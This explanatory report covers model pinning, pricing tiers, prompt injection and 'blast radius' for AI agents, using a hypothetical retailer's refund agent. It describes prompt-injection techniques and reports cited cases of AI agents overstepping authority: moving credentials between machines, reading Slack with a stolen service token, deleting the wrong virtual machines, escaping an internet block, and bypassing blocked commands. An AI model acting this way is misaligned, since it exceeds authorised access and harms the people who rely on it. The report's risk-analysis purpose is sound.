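# Model pinning and matching model tier to blast radius in AI agent deployments

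## Agents, model versions, model tiers and prompt injection

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools, so that the model's output causes actions such as sending mail, running code or changing records. Most companies that use agents rent the model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which sells several models at once and releases new ones every few months. The company's software specifies which model to use in each request. The agent's access to tools and data is set separately, so a company can change either the model or the access without changing the other.

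### One cycle of a mailbox agent

For example, a kitchenware retailer might run an agent on its support mailbox. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. A customer writes that the teapot from order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

A program with no AI in it picks up the message. It sends the provider a request containing the retailer's standing instructions, the email and descriptions of two tools, one for looking up an order and one for issuing a refund. The model returns a structured request with the name of the lookup tool and the order number. The program runs the lookup in the retailer's database, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back. This time the model returns the name of the refund tool, the order number and an amount of $38. The program passes these to the payment service under the retailer's credentials,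 and the service issues the refund. The program then sends the confirmation to the model in a third request, and the model writes a short apology to the customer. Since that output contains no tool request, the loop ends and the program emails the apology.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this division of labour as a contract between application and model. The model never runs anything on its own. It receives a tool's description and results but never its code, and the passwords can stay with the program too. But the simplest programs carry out any well-formed request the model returns. The model's output therefore determines how the program uses the passwords, and the payment service receives a valid call from the retailer's account whether or not the customer deserved the refund.

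The program can also refuse a model's request. In a worked example in Anthropic's *Tutorial*, a calendar tool rejects any event with more than ten attendees and returns the error to the model, which then offers to split the meeting into two sessions. Splitting is helpful for a meeting, but if a retailer caps single refunds at $50, a model could get round the cap by splitting a larger refund, unless the program also adds up what it has already paid out on the order.

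The model itself appears in all this as one line. Adapted to the mailbox, the request looks roughly like this:

```python
response = client.messages.create(
    model="claude-haiku-5-5",
    max_tokens=1024,
    system=standing_instructions,
    tools=[look_up_order, issue_refund],
    messages=conversation,
)
```

The string after `model=` is the model ID, which the program sends to the provider to select a model. If a developer changes only this ID, a different model starts deciding about refunds, with the same tools and credentials. Some IDs name a snapshot, which is one fixed set of model weights. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot, so the model can change even if the ID stays the same.

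### Why makers sell several tiers

A model's tier is its place in its maker's range by size, price and capability. Anthropic's main tiers run from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable; OpenAI's include Luna, Terra and Sol. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, tiers differ mainly in how hard a problem they can reliably handle, how much they cost and how long users wait for an answer. They are not specialized by subject, such as finance or science. A maker with only one model would have to charge either too much for simple tasks such as sorting mail or too little for the most demanding work.

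Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Models overview* as of November 2026. The last column gives the calculated cost of running the mailbox agent on 10,000 messages, assuming three requests per message, each with about 4,000 tokens in and 300 tokens out, and no discounts.

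| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Work Anthropic recommends it for | Cost of 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | demanding reasoning, long agent tasks | $1,320 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | long-running coding and knowledge work | $660 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | a balance of speed and intelligence | $330 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | high-volume classification, extraction, routing | $16.50 |

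If the retailer receives that many messages every day, Sonnet costs it about $120,000 a year and Haiku about $6,000. For a company with dozens of such agents, the choice of tier can determine which ones it can afford to run. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5* likewise argues that small models handle most repetitive work, so the price per task determines what a business can afford to automate.

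The price gap is recent. Haiku 4.5, the previous small model, cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to The Indian Express. That is half the price of Sonnet 5.5. When Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 on 7 October 2026, Sonnet 5.5 went from two times the small model's price to twenty times for short prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists higher rates of $0.50 and $2.50 for prompts above 100,000 tokens, but a complaint about a teapot is far shorter than that.

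List prices slightly overstate the saving from using the cheap model. Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into slightly more tokens than Haiku 4.5 did, and some customers send long prompts, so Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) puts the average saving over Haiku 4.5 at about 75 per cent, compared with 90 per cent on the short-prompt price list. Caching also narrows the dollar gap between Haiku and Sonnet. Each request in the agent loop repeats the instructions and the conversation so far, and providers charge less for that repeated text. Sonnet 5.5's discounted rate is now $0.10 per million tokens, The Free Press Journal reported, the same as Haiku's ordinary input rate.

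Anthropic recommends starting with the most intelligent generally available model because, it says, a stronger model often needs fewer turns and less thinking to get a task right, so each task can cost less even if each token costs more. Starting with a small model also makes it harder to tell whether a failure came from the model or from how the developers set up the agent. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, but customers can check it by measuring what their own tasks cost. For the mailbox agent, the argument that a stronger model costs less per task has become hard to defend. When Haiku was half the price of Sonnet, it lost its cost advantage if it used twice as many tokens. It would now have to use twenty times as many, and the job takes only three requests.

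Speed favors the same choice, since Anthropic markets Haiku 5.5 for live support, among other uses. Its model guide, however, describes Sonnet as often the best choice for high-frequency work with customers. That advice may predate Haiku 5.5, since the guide's worked example uses Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.

Model prices will keep changing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, described an industry price war in which Anthropic had priced its newest top models 20 per cent below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each such announcement gives a company that picks its model on cost a reason to reconsider its choice.

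### Prompt injection

This arithmetic leaves out who writes to the mailbox. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker. Suppose a customer asks about delivery times and adds, in white text on a white background, an instruction to end the reply with a limerick about penguins. If the reply contains one, the injection has worked, and someone with only an email address has steered the retailer's agent. The limerick is harmless, but the agent can also call the refund tool in the same loop, so an attacker could try to trigger a refund the same way.

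OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model by placing malicious instructions in the conversation. That definition is awkward to apply to an agent that handles the retailer's email. Nobody at the retailer types anything once the agent is running, so everything after the standing instructions and tool descriptions either comes from a customer or follows from what a customer wrote. The agent can't ignore every request it finds in an email, because handling requests like "please refund my teapot" is its job. Customers may ask for things under the retailer's policy, but they may not rewrite the policy. The model has to tell these two kinds of request apart from the wording alone, and attackers have every reason to make that difficult. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that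 the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than blunt commands to override earlier instructions.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no equivalent separation. A model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts the next token from all of it. The developer may distinguish between the two, but the model does not enforce that distinction.

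Providers label each passage with its role, such as system instructions, user message or tool result, and train models to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this falls short because models judge who is speaking largely by how the text sounds, and tend to go by the sound when it conflicts with the label. The sender of an email can therefore write it to sound like a user message or system instructions, even though the provider controls the labels.

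The same paper distinguishes two ways a model might resist an attack. The model might recognise that a passage came from outside and carries no authority, which would also protect it against new wordings. Or it might recognise the wording from training, which helps only against attacks like those it has seen. Ye and colleagues think the evidence points to the second. If they are right, a good record against known attacks is weaker evidence of resistance to new ones than a buyer would hope.

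David C calls a language model in this position an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but David C doubts that this one can, and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and the damage instead. OpenAI has conceded much the same about its own products. After it launched a browser with a built-in agent, Fortune (2025) quoted the company as writing that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This statement is more credible than the usual assurances because a vendor has little to gain from making it.

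### Two decisions

A company that runs the mailbox agent has to decide whether the model may change without review. Pinning means naming one snapshot for a task and changing it only after review. Without pinning, a new model can start handling refunds as soon as a provider moves an alias or a developer edits one line to save money, even if nobody has considered how the new model responds to instructions hidden in white text on a white background.

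The company also has to decide which model gets which access. A common approach is to match the model's tier to the agent's blast radius, meaning the harm the agent could do with its access if it made a mistake, was hijacked or exceeded its task. OpenClaw is software that connects a language model to chat channels, mail, files and a command line, and *Prompt injection*, part of its documentation, advises, "If you must use a smaller model, reduce blast radius". This means giving the agent read-only tools, a sandbox (an environment closed off from the rest of the machine), little access to files and a short list of permitted actions. OpenClaw recommends the best tier of the latest generation for any agent that can run tools or touch files and networks, and it warns against weaker tiers for inboxes that strangers can write to. It considers small models usually fine for a chat assistant with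 trusted input and no tools.

The warning applies to the kitchenware retailer. To follow the rule, it can either pay for a model near the top of the range, at $660 or $1,320 per 10,000 messages on the figures above, or keep Haiku at $16.50, remove the refund tool and have an employee approve each payment. The rule depends on an empirical claim, that smaller and older models follow injected instructions more readily, and on a judgement that the difference is large enough to decide what an agent should be allowed to access. The words "latest generation" are also hard to reconcile with pinning, since a pinned model stops being the latest as soon as its maker releases another.

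David C endorses a principle from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. A stranger who emails the retailer can't issue refunds, so under this principle the agent shouldn't be able to issue them either when it reads the stranger's email, whichever model the agent uses.

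## What pinning a model version fixes and what it leaves free to change

The mailbox agent's request sets `model="claude-haiku-5-5"`. Whether this pins the model depends on the provider's naming scheme, and providers use similar-looking names for four different things.

| Kind of name | Example | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` | one fixed set of weights |
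| Dateless snapshot | `claude-sonnet-4-6` | one fixed set of weights |
| Alias | `claude-sonnet-4-5` | whichever snapshot the provider points it at |
| Product or tier name | Sonnet, or GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT | whatever the maker currently sells under that name, sometimes two models at once |

Anthropic may point the ID `claude-sonnet-4-5` at a newer snapshot, but it promises never to do so with the similar-looking `claude-sonnet-4-6`. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that before the 4.6 generation, every snapshot's ID included a date, and Anthropic also offered a shorter alias, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5`, for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. From the 4.6 generation on, IDs have no date, and each short ID refers to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic releases improved versions under new IDs.

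Under this rule, `claude-haiku-5-5` names a snapshot, so the retailer's developer chose a fixed version without intending to. To finish pinning it, the retailer still has to require a review before anyone edits that line.

Cloud resellers offer the same Claude snapshots under different model IDs. Amazon Bedrock puts `anthropic.` in front of the ID. Some models there, including Fable 5.2, also take a prefix such as `global.` or `us.` because AWS serves them from several regions. Google Cloud uses Anthropic's format for newer models and puts an @ sign before the date for older ones.

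A familiar name can also mean something different when a developer moves an agent to a reseller. In OpenAI's API, `chat-latest` is an alias that OpenAI regularly points at newer models. In Foundry, Microsoft's model catalogue, GPT-chat-latest is the product name of a particular release, which follows the usual notice periods for preview models. When Microsoft introduced the name, it was still evaluating ways to offer continuously updated models.

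All this makes unpinned calls hard to find by searching the code. A search for IDs without a date wrongly flags `claude-sonnet-4-6`, while a search that accepts any ID with a version number misses `claude-sonnet-4-5` and `gpt-5.3-chat-latest`. OpenAI released the latter, an alias, on 3 March 2026 and moved it to a newer model 13 days later, according to its *Changelog* (2026). A reliable check needs a list of each provider's snapshots, and someone has to keep it current.

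*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists "No Model Version Pinning" among nine poor practices in code that calls language models. The researchers' detection tool found at least one of the nine in 73.5 per cent of 692 open-source projects. The share flagged for a missing pin can't be higher than that and may be far lower, because the total also counts projects flagged only for other practices, such as omitting a system message. When the researchers compared the tool's results with their own manual audit of 381 files, 91.3 per cent of its warnings were correct, and it caught 71.8 per cent of the real cases.

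### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's older snapshots have dates in their IDs, as in `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, but its newer ones often don't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* reference page says that a snapshot locks in a version of the model so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. The page lists the model's snapshots and aliases together, and the only name listed is `gpt-5.6-sol`. The natural reading is that this dateless name is a snapshot, as it would be at Anthropic, but the list doesn't label it as one.

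OpenAI still does this. Its *Versjonsmerknader* (2026), release notes in Norwegian, list the API name of a model released on 26 October as `gpt-6.1-terra`. GPT-5.6 is no longer the newest family, since OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, but it remains the best illustration of how a name can split.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on 9 July 2026, then released new versions of Sol and Luna under the same names on 6 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update (a maker's report on a model's tests and safeguards), identifies the versions by month and states that the August versions are distinct from the July ones and do not replace them. Chats in ChatGPT used the August versions, while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. Two colleagues could therefore both select GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day, one in Chat and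 one in Codex, and use different models.

The system card gives no API names, so developers had to work out from other documents which version their programs would get. According to its changelog for the same day, OpenAI moved `chat-latest` to the newest model for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers, which was the August Sol, but recommended `gpt-5.6-sol` for production use. The changelog lists no new model behind `gpt-5.6-sol`, so that name presumably still referred to the July version.

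| Where the customer uses it | Name | Version after the August update |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT chat, Plus and Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | August |
| ChatGPT chat, Free and Go | GPT-5.6 Luna | August |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | July |
| API | `chat-latest` | August Sol |
| API | `gpt-5.6-sol`, and its alias `gpt-5.6` | July, by inference |
| API | `gpt-5.6-luna` | July, by inference |

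One statement in OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), doesn't fit the table. The announcement described the August Sol as available only in ChatGPT's Chat experience, which is hard to reconcile with `chat-latest`. That description may have been meant to cover only OpenAI's apps. Either way, a company that wanted to know which model its program was calling had to compare three documents and still infer the answer.

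The July and August versions of Sol performed similarly in most of the tests that OpenAI reported for both. On a set of cybersecurity prompts drawn from real use, the safety score rose from 0.981 in July to 0.999 in August, but on a synthetic set it fell from 0.998 to 0.982. If the scores are shares of acceptable answers, failures per thousand fell from 19 to 1 on the real prompts and rose from 2 to 18 on the synthetic ones. OpenAI doesn't give the size of either set, so some of this may be noise. The card compares the August Sol's resistance to prompt injection with that of earlier models from ChatGPT's Instant line, but not with that of the July Sol. A company whose agent reads strangers' email therefore couldn't tell from the card whether the newer Sol resisted injection better or worse than the older one.

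A customer who had used `chat-latest` since early May would have seen much larger changes. OpenAI moved the alias on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August, so the customer's program would have called four models in about three months. Judging by the dates, they were GPT-5.5 Instant, its May and June updates and the August Sol. The system card reports that, without the filters OpenAI normally runs around the model, they gave acceptable answers to deliberately difficult prompts about gore 60, 80, 83 and 77 per cent of the time, respectively.

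The meaning of the alias also changed. In July, OpenAI's *Chat Latest* defined it as the latest Instant model in ChatGPT. In August it became the latest model for Plus and Pro subscribers, which moved it from the Instant line to Sol. This change can affect security as well as quality, because a more capable model may be able to do more with the same tools.

### What can change while the ID stays the same

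If the retailer pins Haiku 5.5 and leaves the pin in place, the weights stay fixed. But replies to customers' emails also depend on the provider's serving layer, which includes request routing, safety classifiers (separate programs that screen for harmful content), sampling and default settings. Anthropic warns that it can change this infrastructure without changing the model ID, and that updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. If a stable model starts acting differently, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

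A stricter classifier, for instance, might block a customer's email asking how to sharpen a boning knife, although the model itself would have answered it as before. Sampling picks each token from the probabilities the model has calculated. The pick normally involves chance, so the same email can produce two different replies even if nothing has changed, and a single odd reply is weak evidence of a change. Anthropic also promises not to update an ID's "configuration", which it doesn't define, but it counts the sampling logic as infrastructure.

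The differences aren't always minor. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure faults that had degraded Claude's answers over the previous weeks. Some requests for Sonnet 4 had gone to servers configured for much longer prompts. A configuration error on other servers made models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and a compiler bug interfered with how models selected likely next tokens. None of these faults involved new weights, so even a customer who had pinned an exact model version could have received the garbled replies.

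OpenAI's changelog for 2026 contains milder examples. On 3 February OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster for API customers and stated that the weights were unchanged. On 13 March it fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that converts a picture into a form the model can process, and told customers that some image tasks might improve. A retailer that used GPT-5.4 to examine photographs of cracked teapots would have been using a slightly different system after the fix, under the same name. The new system was presumably better, but the retailer would need to recheck any refund rule it had tuned to the old one.

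Default settings can change too. On 29 May, OpenAI changed its default prompt caching from temporary storage in memory to 24-hour retention for customers without a zero-data-retention arrangement. The change is unlikely to alter replies, but it matters to a company that has made promises to its customers about their data.

Other settings affect the answers directly. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it set the default effort to medium, so a program that left the setting blank ran at medium. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues also include unset reasoning effort and unset temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, in their nine poor practices. A developer can prevent both by writing the values into the request, next to the model ID.

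A model's reasoning setting can affect its answers even when the version is pinned. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, using about 1.35 million requests. With reasoning off, Opus 5's answers shifted with the wording of the question, the order of the options and the labels on them. At maximum reasoning, all these effects were small. A company that pins Opus 5 but not its reasoning setting therefore leaves open how much these details affect its answers.

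The reasoning setting also affects how a buyer should read published scores. OpenAI ran its safety tests on the August GPT-5.6 models at the lowest reasoning setting in ChatGPT, because most people use the models that way, and ran its capability tests at the highest. Neither set of tests covers an agent that runs at medium effort.

The customer's own prompt can matter as much as anything the provider does. Huang also asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate request, whether it opposed it. A consistent model would answer yes to one question and no to the other. Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning off, tended to answer no to both, scoring −0.91 on a scale where −1 means it always does, although Huang notes that the data for this model are incomplete. The questions concerned moral dilemmas, not refunds, but a developer who rewrites "Should we approve this refund?"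 as "Should we refuse this refund?" would be unwise to assume that the pinned model will make the same decisions.

Tools and data can also change while the model is pinned. If the payment service starts to read amounts in cents, the model's request to refund 38 for a $38 teapot will return only 38 cents. If someone in marketing shortens the returns period on a policy page that the agent consults, the agent will begin to refuse refunds it would have granted the day before. To a customer, these failures would look as if the model had got worse, even though it hadn't changed.

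For this reason, a company that approves an agent needs to approve its whole configuration, meaning the snapshot, settings, prompt, tools, permissions and data sources. The company can record most of that itself, but it doesn't control the provider's serving layer, so there it can only note the date of each test. Huang treats the serving date, the model version and the form of the request as part of what the study measured.

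### A claim that a pinned model changed

A customer who suspects that the weights have changed can't inspect them and can only judge from the text the provider returns. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June versions of GPT-4, but these were separate snapshots with their own IDs. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, makes the stronger claim that a model changed while its dated ID stayed the same.

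Liu studied what happens when one model learns from another's verdicts. DeepSeek-chat answered questions using one of eleven prompting strategies, such as reasoning by analogy or citing evidence. GPT-4o (`gpt-4o-2024-08-06`) then compared each answer with one DeepSeek-chat had written using a standard step-by-step strategy. A program raised the strategy's weight if GPT-4o preferred the new answer and lowered it otherwise. It then chose the next strategy at random, in proportion to the weights.

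Liu trained the agent on visual tasks, which the models received as text descriptions, sometimes from a fresh start and sometimes after earlier training on text tasks. The question was how far the earlier training shifted the final weights:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{text then visual}} - w_{\text{visual}} \rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{visual}} \rVert}$$

Each $w$ is a list of eleven weights, one per strategy, and the bars denote its length as a vector. A $\gamma$ of 0 means the earlier training had no lasting effect on the weights, and a $\gamma$ of 1 means the shift is as large as the weight vector.

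In May 2026, eight runs gave an average $\gamma$ of 1.176, with values from 0.738 to 1.741. In June, Liu repeated the identical protocol with the same model ID, and all eight runs gave exactly 0. Liu concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation.

But an exact 0 is a strange result for a judge whose preferences have changed. The program picks strategies partly by chance, so two rounds of training should leave somewhat different weights whatever the judge prefers. Even a judge that answered at random drove the weights well apart in Liu's baseline. The simplest explanation for identical weights eight times in a row is that the weights never moved, perhaps because GPT-4o's verdicts did not arrive or the program could not read them. Something similar seems to have happened in a separate accuracy test with GPT-4o, which produced perfectly even weights and an accuracy of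 zero. Liu excluded that test as a data artefact.

The effect also came back on 27 June, when Liu called the same snapshot again and five runs averaged 1.254, with no zeros. If OpenAI had replaced the weights between May and the earlier June runs, it would have had to restore the old behaviour by then. The intermediary had certainly changed, since the May runs and the June runs that gave zeros went through api2d, and the rerun went through DMXAPI. If anything, the different result through a different intermediary makes api2d more suspect, though Liu takes the rerun as evidence that the intermediary was not to blame. api2d could have had a fault or passed the requests to another model under the same name.

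A test on OpenAI's own service would help, but Liu gives contradictory accounts of whether one took place. In the list of further experiments, Liu marks an "official API replication" as completed, although it went through DMXAPI. In the limitations section, Liu describes such a replication as not attempted.

On this evidence, the most likely cause is a fault in Liu's program or at api2d. A temporary serving fault at OpenAI is possible, and new weights are the least likely explanation. Liu's p-value, below 0.0001, shows only that the May and June batches differ. Liu has planned but not run a more useful check, which is to repeat the protocol with an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on a rented machine. If the zeros appeared there too, the protocol itself would be producing them, because no provider could have changed the weights.

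Liu recommends that researchers record the judge model's version and date and repeat their baseline measurements every month. This is sensible whatever caused the zeros, because it would catch a broken program as readily as a changed model.

### What a pin guarantees

When a company pins a snapshot, the provider promises to serve every request it receives under that ID with the same weights until it retires the ID. Anthropic makes this promise explicitly for its model IDs, and OpenAI describes its snapshots in similar terms. The company has to trust the provider to keep the promise, and any reseller or router in between to pass the ID on unchanged. The promise doesn't guarantee identical replies, and it doesn't cover the serving layer, settings the company left blank, or the company's own prompt, tools and data.

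## Blast radius, and how a model change enlarges it without a decision

If an agent that only sorts mail into folders gets a new model overnight, the worst likely result is misfiled mail. The kitchenware retailer's support agent can pay out money, so its blast radius is larger and it has a greater need for a pinned model.

### The parts of blast radius

An agent's blast radius depends on what data it can read, which actions it can take, whose authority it uses, whether anyone can undo the results, and how far the harm can spread before somebody stops it. The retailer could build its mailbox agent with a large blast radius or a small one:

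| Part | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | any order in the database | orders placed by the customer who wrote |
| Actions it can take | issues refunds, sends email | drafts both for an employee |
| Authority it uses | the retailer's payment account | the rights of the customer who wrote |
| Undoing the results | the money and the email have gone | the employee deletes the draft |
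| Spread | every message, all day | the program stops at a daily refund total |

Authority is easy to overlook because a list of tools doesn't show it. The same lookup tool exposes every customer's address if it logs in as the retailer, but only one address if it logs in as the customer who wrote in. The principle David C endorsed would require the customer's login.

How far an agent's errors spread depends largely on how long it runs before someone stops it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In two and a half hours, a mailbox agent that receives 10,000 messages a day would handle more than 1,000 of them. Even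 with each refund capped at $50, it could pay out over $50,000.

A company can also start with a list of possible harms and check which ones its agent could cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and sorts the bad outcomes into seven categories: unauthorised transactions, data exfiltration (sending data somewhere it shouldn't go), destructive actions, service disruption, weakened security, unauthorised external communication and circumvented restrictions. The mailbox agent could make unauthorised transactions, leak data and send unauthorised emails, but it has no tool for deleting records or changing security settings. If the retailer later adds one, it can use the list to see which new kinds of harm become possible.

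Blast radius is how much harm an agent could do, however likely that harm is. If the agent wrongly refunds $50 on each of 10,000 messages in a day, the retailer loses $500,000. A daily refund limit of $5,000 would cap the loss at that amount without making bad days any less likely. A model that attackers fool half as often would make bad days rarer, but the retailer could still lose $500,000 in a day. The retailer can calculate its worst possible loss from its own tools and limits, whereas the likelihood depends on strangers and on a model it can't inspect.

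### Permitted reach and usable reach

That calculation works only if the retailer knows everything the agent's tools can access. Suppose the retailer lets the agent run commands on a server to search the courier's log files for missing parcels. Two years earlier, a developer left a password for the payment account in a backup folder on the same server, and payments made with it have no cap. Command-line access brings the password within the agent's permitted reach, which is everything its credentials and tools technically allow.

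A weak model might search the log, find nothing and apologise to the customer. It never opens the backup folder, so the password stays outside the agent's usable reach, which is the part of its permitted reach that the current model can exploit. A stronger model might find the same log empty, search the server for another copy and discover the password. If it uses the password to issue a refund that the ordinary tool had rejected, the agent's usable reach has grown even though nobody changed a permission.

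OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar case among the company's own staff. A job on a remote machine couldn't read its cloud files, so GPT-5.6 Sol found login tokens stored on another machine, copied them across and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to move credentials between machines. In a later simulation, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. According to OpenAI, the model took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service, again without explicit permission.

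Permitted reach determines the most harm an agent could do with any model, while usable reach determines the most it could do with its current model. A company that has watched an agent work for six months has seen only part of the agent's usable reach. The company can estimate permitted reach by auditing the server, but the audit has to find every stray password that a future model might find.

### The argument for pinning

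The gap between the two kinds of reach gives a company a reason to pin the model even if it has no complaint about the newer one:

1. The company approved the agent's access after watching one model use it.
2. Part of the safety it saw came from what that model could not do or would not do.
3. A successor differs in both.
4. If the company calls the model through an alias, the successor inherits the access.
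5. So the agent's power grows, although nobody decided that it should.

The argument proves only that the company no longer knows what the agent can do with its access. The agent's power may not have grown, because a successor model could be weaker or more careful. The conclusion that power grows holds only if successors are usually more capable, less restrained or both.

Safety came partly from the old model's shortcomings, a trade-off that model makers also discuss. In a statement reported in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a balance between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into difficulty. A model that gives up at an empty log file is lazy in this sense, but it is also safe for the retailer with a forgotten password on its server. When OpenAI or Anthropic makes the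 next model more persistent, most customers get a better product, but the retailer loses a safeguard it may not have known it had.

### Changes in ability

The evidence on ability is strong, even for small models. The Free Press Journal reported Anthropic's own results for Haiku 4.5 and its successor on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary computer software.

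| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.0% | 39.2% | 70.6% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline subset | 15.7% | 72.4% | 83.9% |

On OSWorld, Haiku 4.5 scored 68 points below today's Sonnet, while Haiku 5.5 scores less than 12 points below it. A company that approved computer access for "a Haiku" because Haiku models were limited would need to reconsider that approval. The model's vendor reported these figures, but a favourable test set-up would not easily explain gaps this large.

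The zero means that Haiku 4.5 finished none of the benchmark's tasks. It might still have been able to find the password, because opening a backup folder and reading a password takes much less skill than most of those tasks. The retailer can conclude only that the older model usually failed at long command-line jobs and that the newer one often succeeds.

Haiku 5.5 is also the first Haiku with an adjustable effort setting, so a single snapshot now covers a range of abilities. Its cybersecurity safeguards are stricter than Haiku 4.5's and block penetration testing (attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses), which offsets some of the gain in ability. They may do little about the forgotten password, because using one to finish a customer's refund doesn't look much like an attack.

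How much a model change enlarges the blast radius depends on the agent's tools. The original mailbox agent could only look up orders and issue refunds. It had no command line or screen, so moving it from Haiku 4.5 to 5.5 would have barely changed what it could do. With the command line added, the same change could matter a great deal.

Among the largest models, a new version can succeed every time at a task that an earlier version always failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol had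 failed every time. OpenAI released Sol and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks apart.

In the test described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems. The models started with access to the network but no login for the company's domain, and AISI had turned off their safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, some Windows security features were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

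Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI tested a pre-release version and the public one has stricter safeguards. These are good reasons not to apply the success rate to a real company, but they matter less for the comparison between versions, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network.

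### Changes in conduct

A model's conduct, meaning whether it stays within what the user has authorised, changes less predictably than its ability. Conduct got worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared the two by taking coding conversations from its own staff, having each model produce the next turn, and using another model to simulate the tools. A monitor then graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

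OpenAI found that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and saw a similar increase in actual use by staff. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it picked three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that some of the lost work may have had no other copy. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and found that instructions stressing persistence can make the problem worse.

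GPT-6 Astra then improved on Sol in almost every comparison that OpenAI published, but AISI found a large change for the worse, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install.

| What the test counted | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
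| Severity 3 or above in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | OpenAI | 73 | 34 |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or bypassed a command that a reviewing model had blocked | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits target during very hard cyber tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Made an unauthorised transaction in simulated office work | OpenAI | 38.0% | 6.8% |
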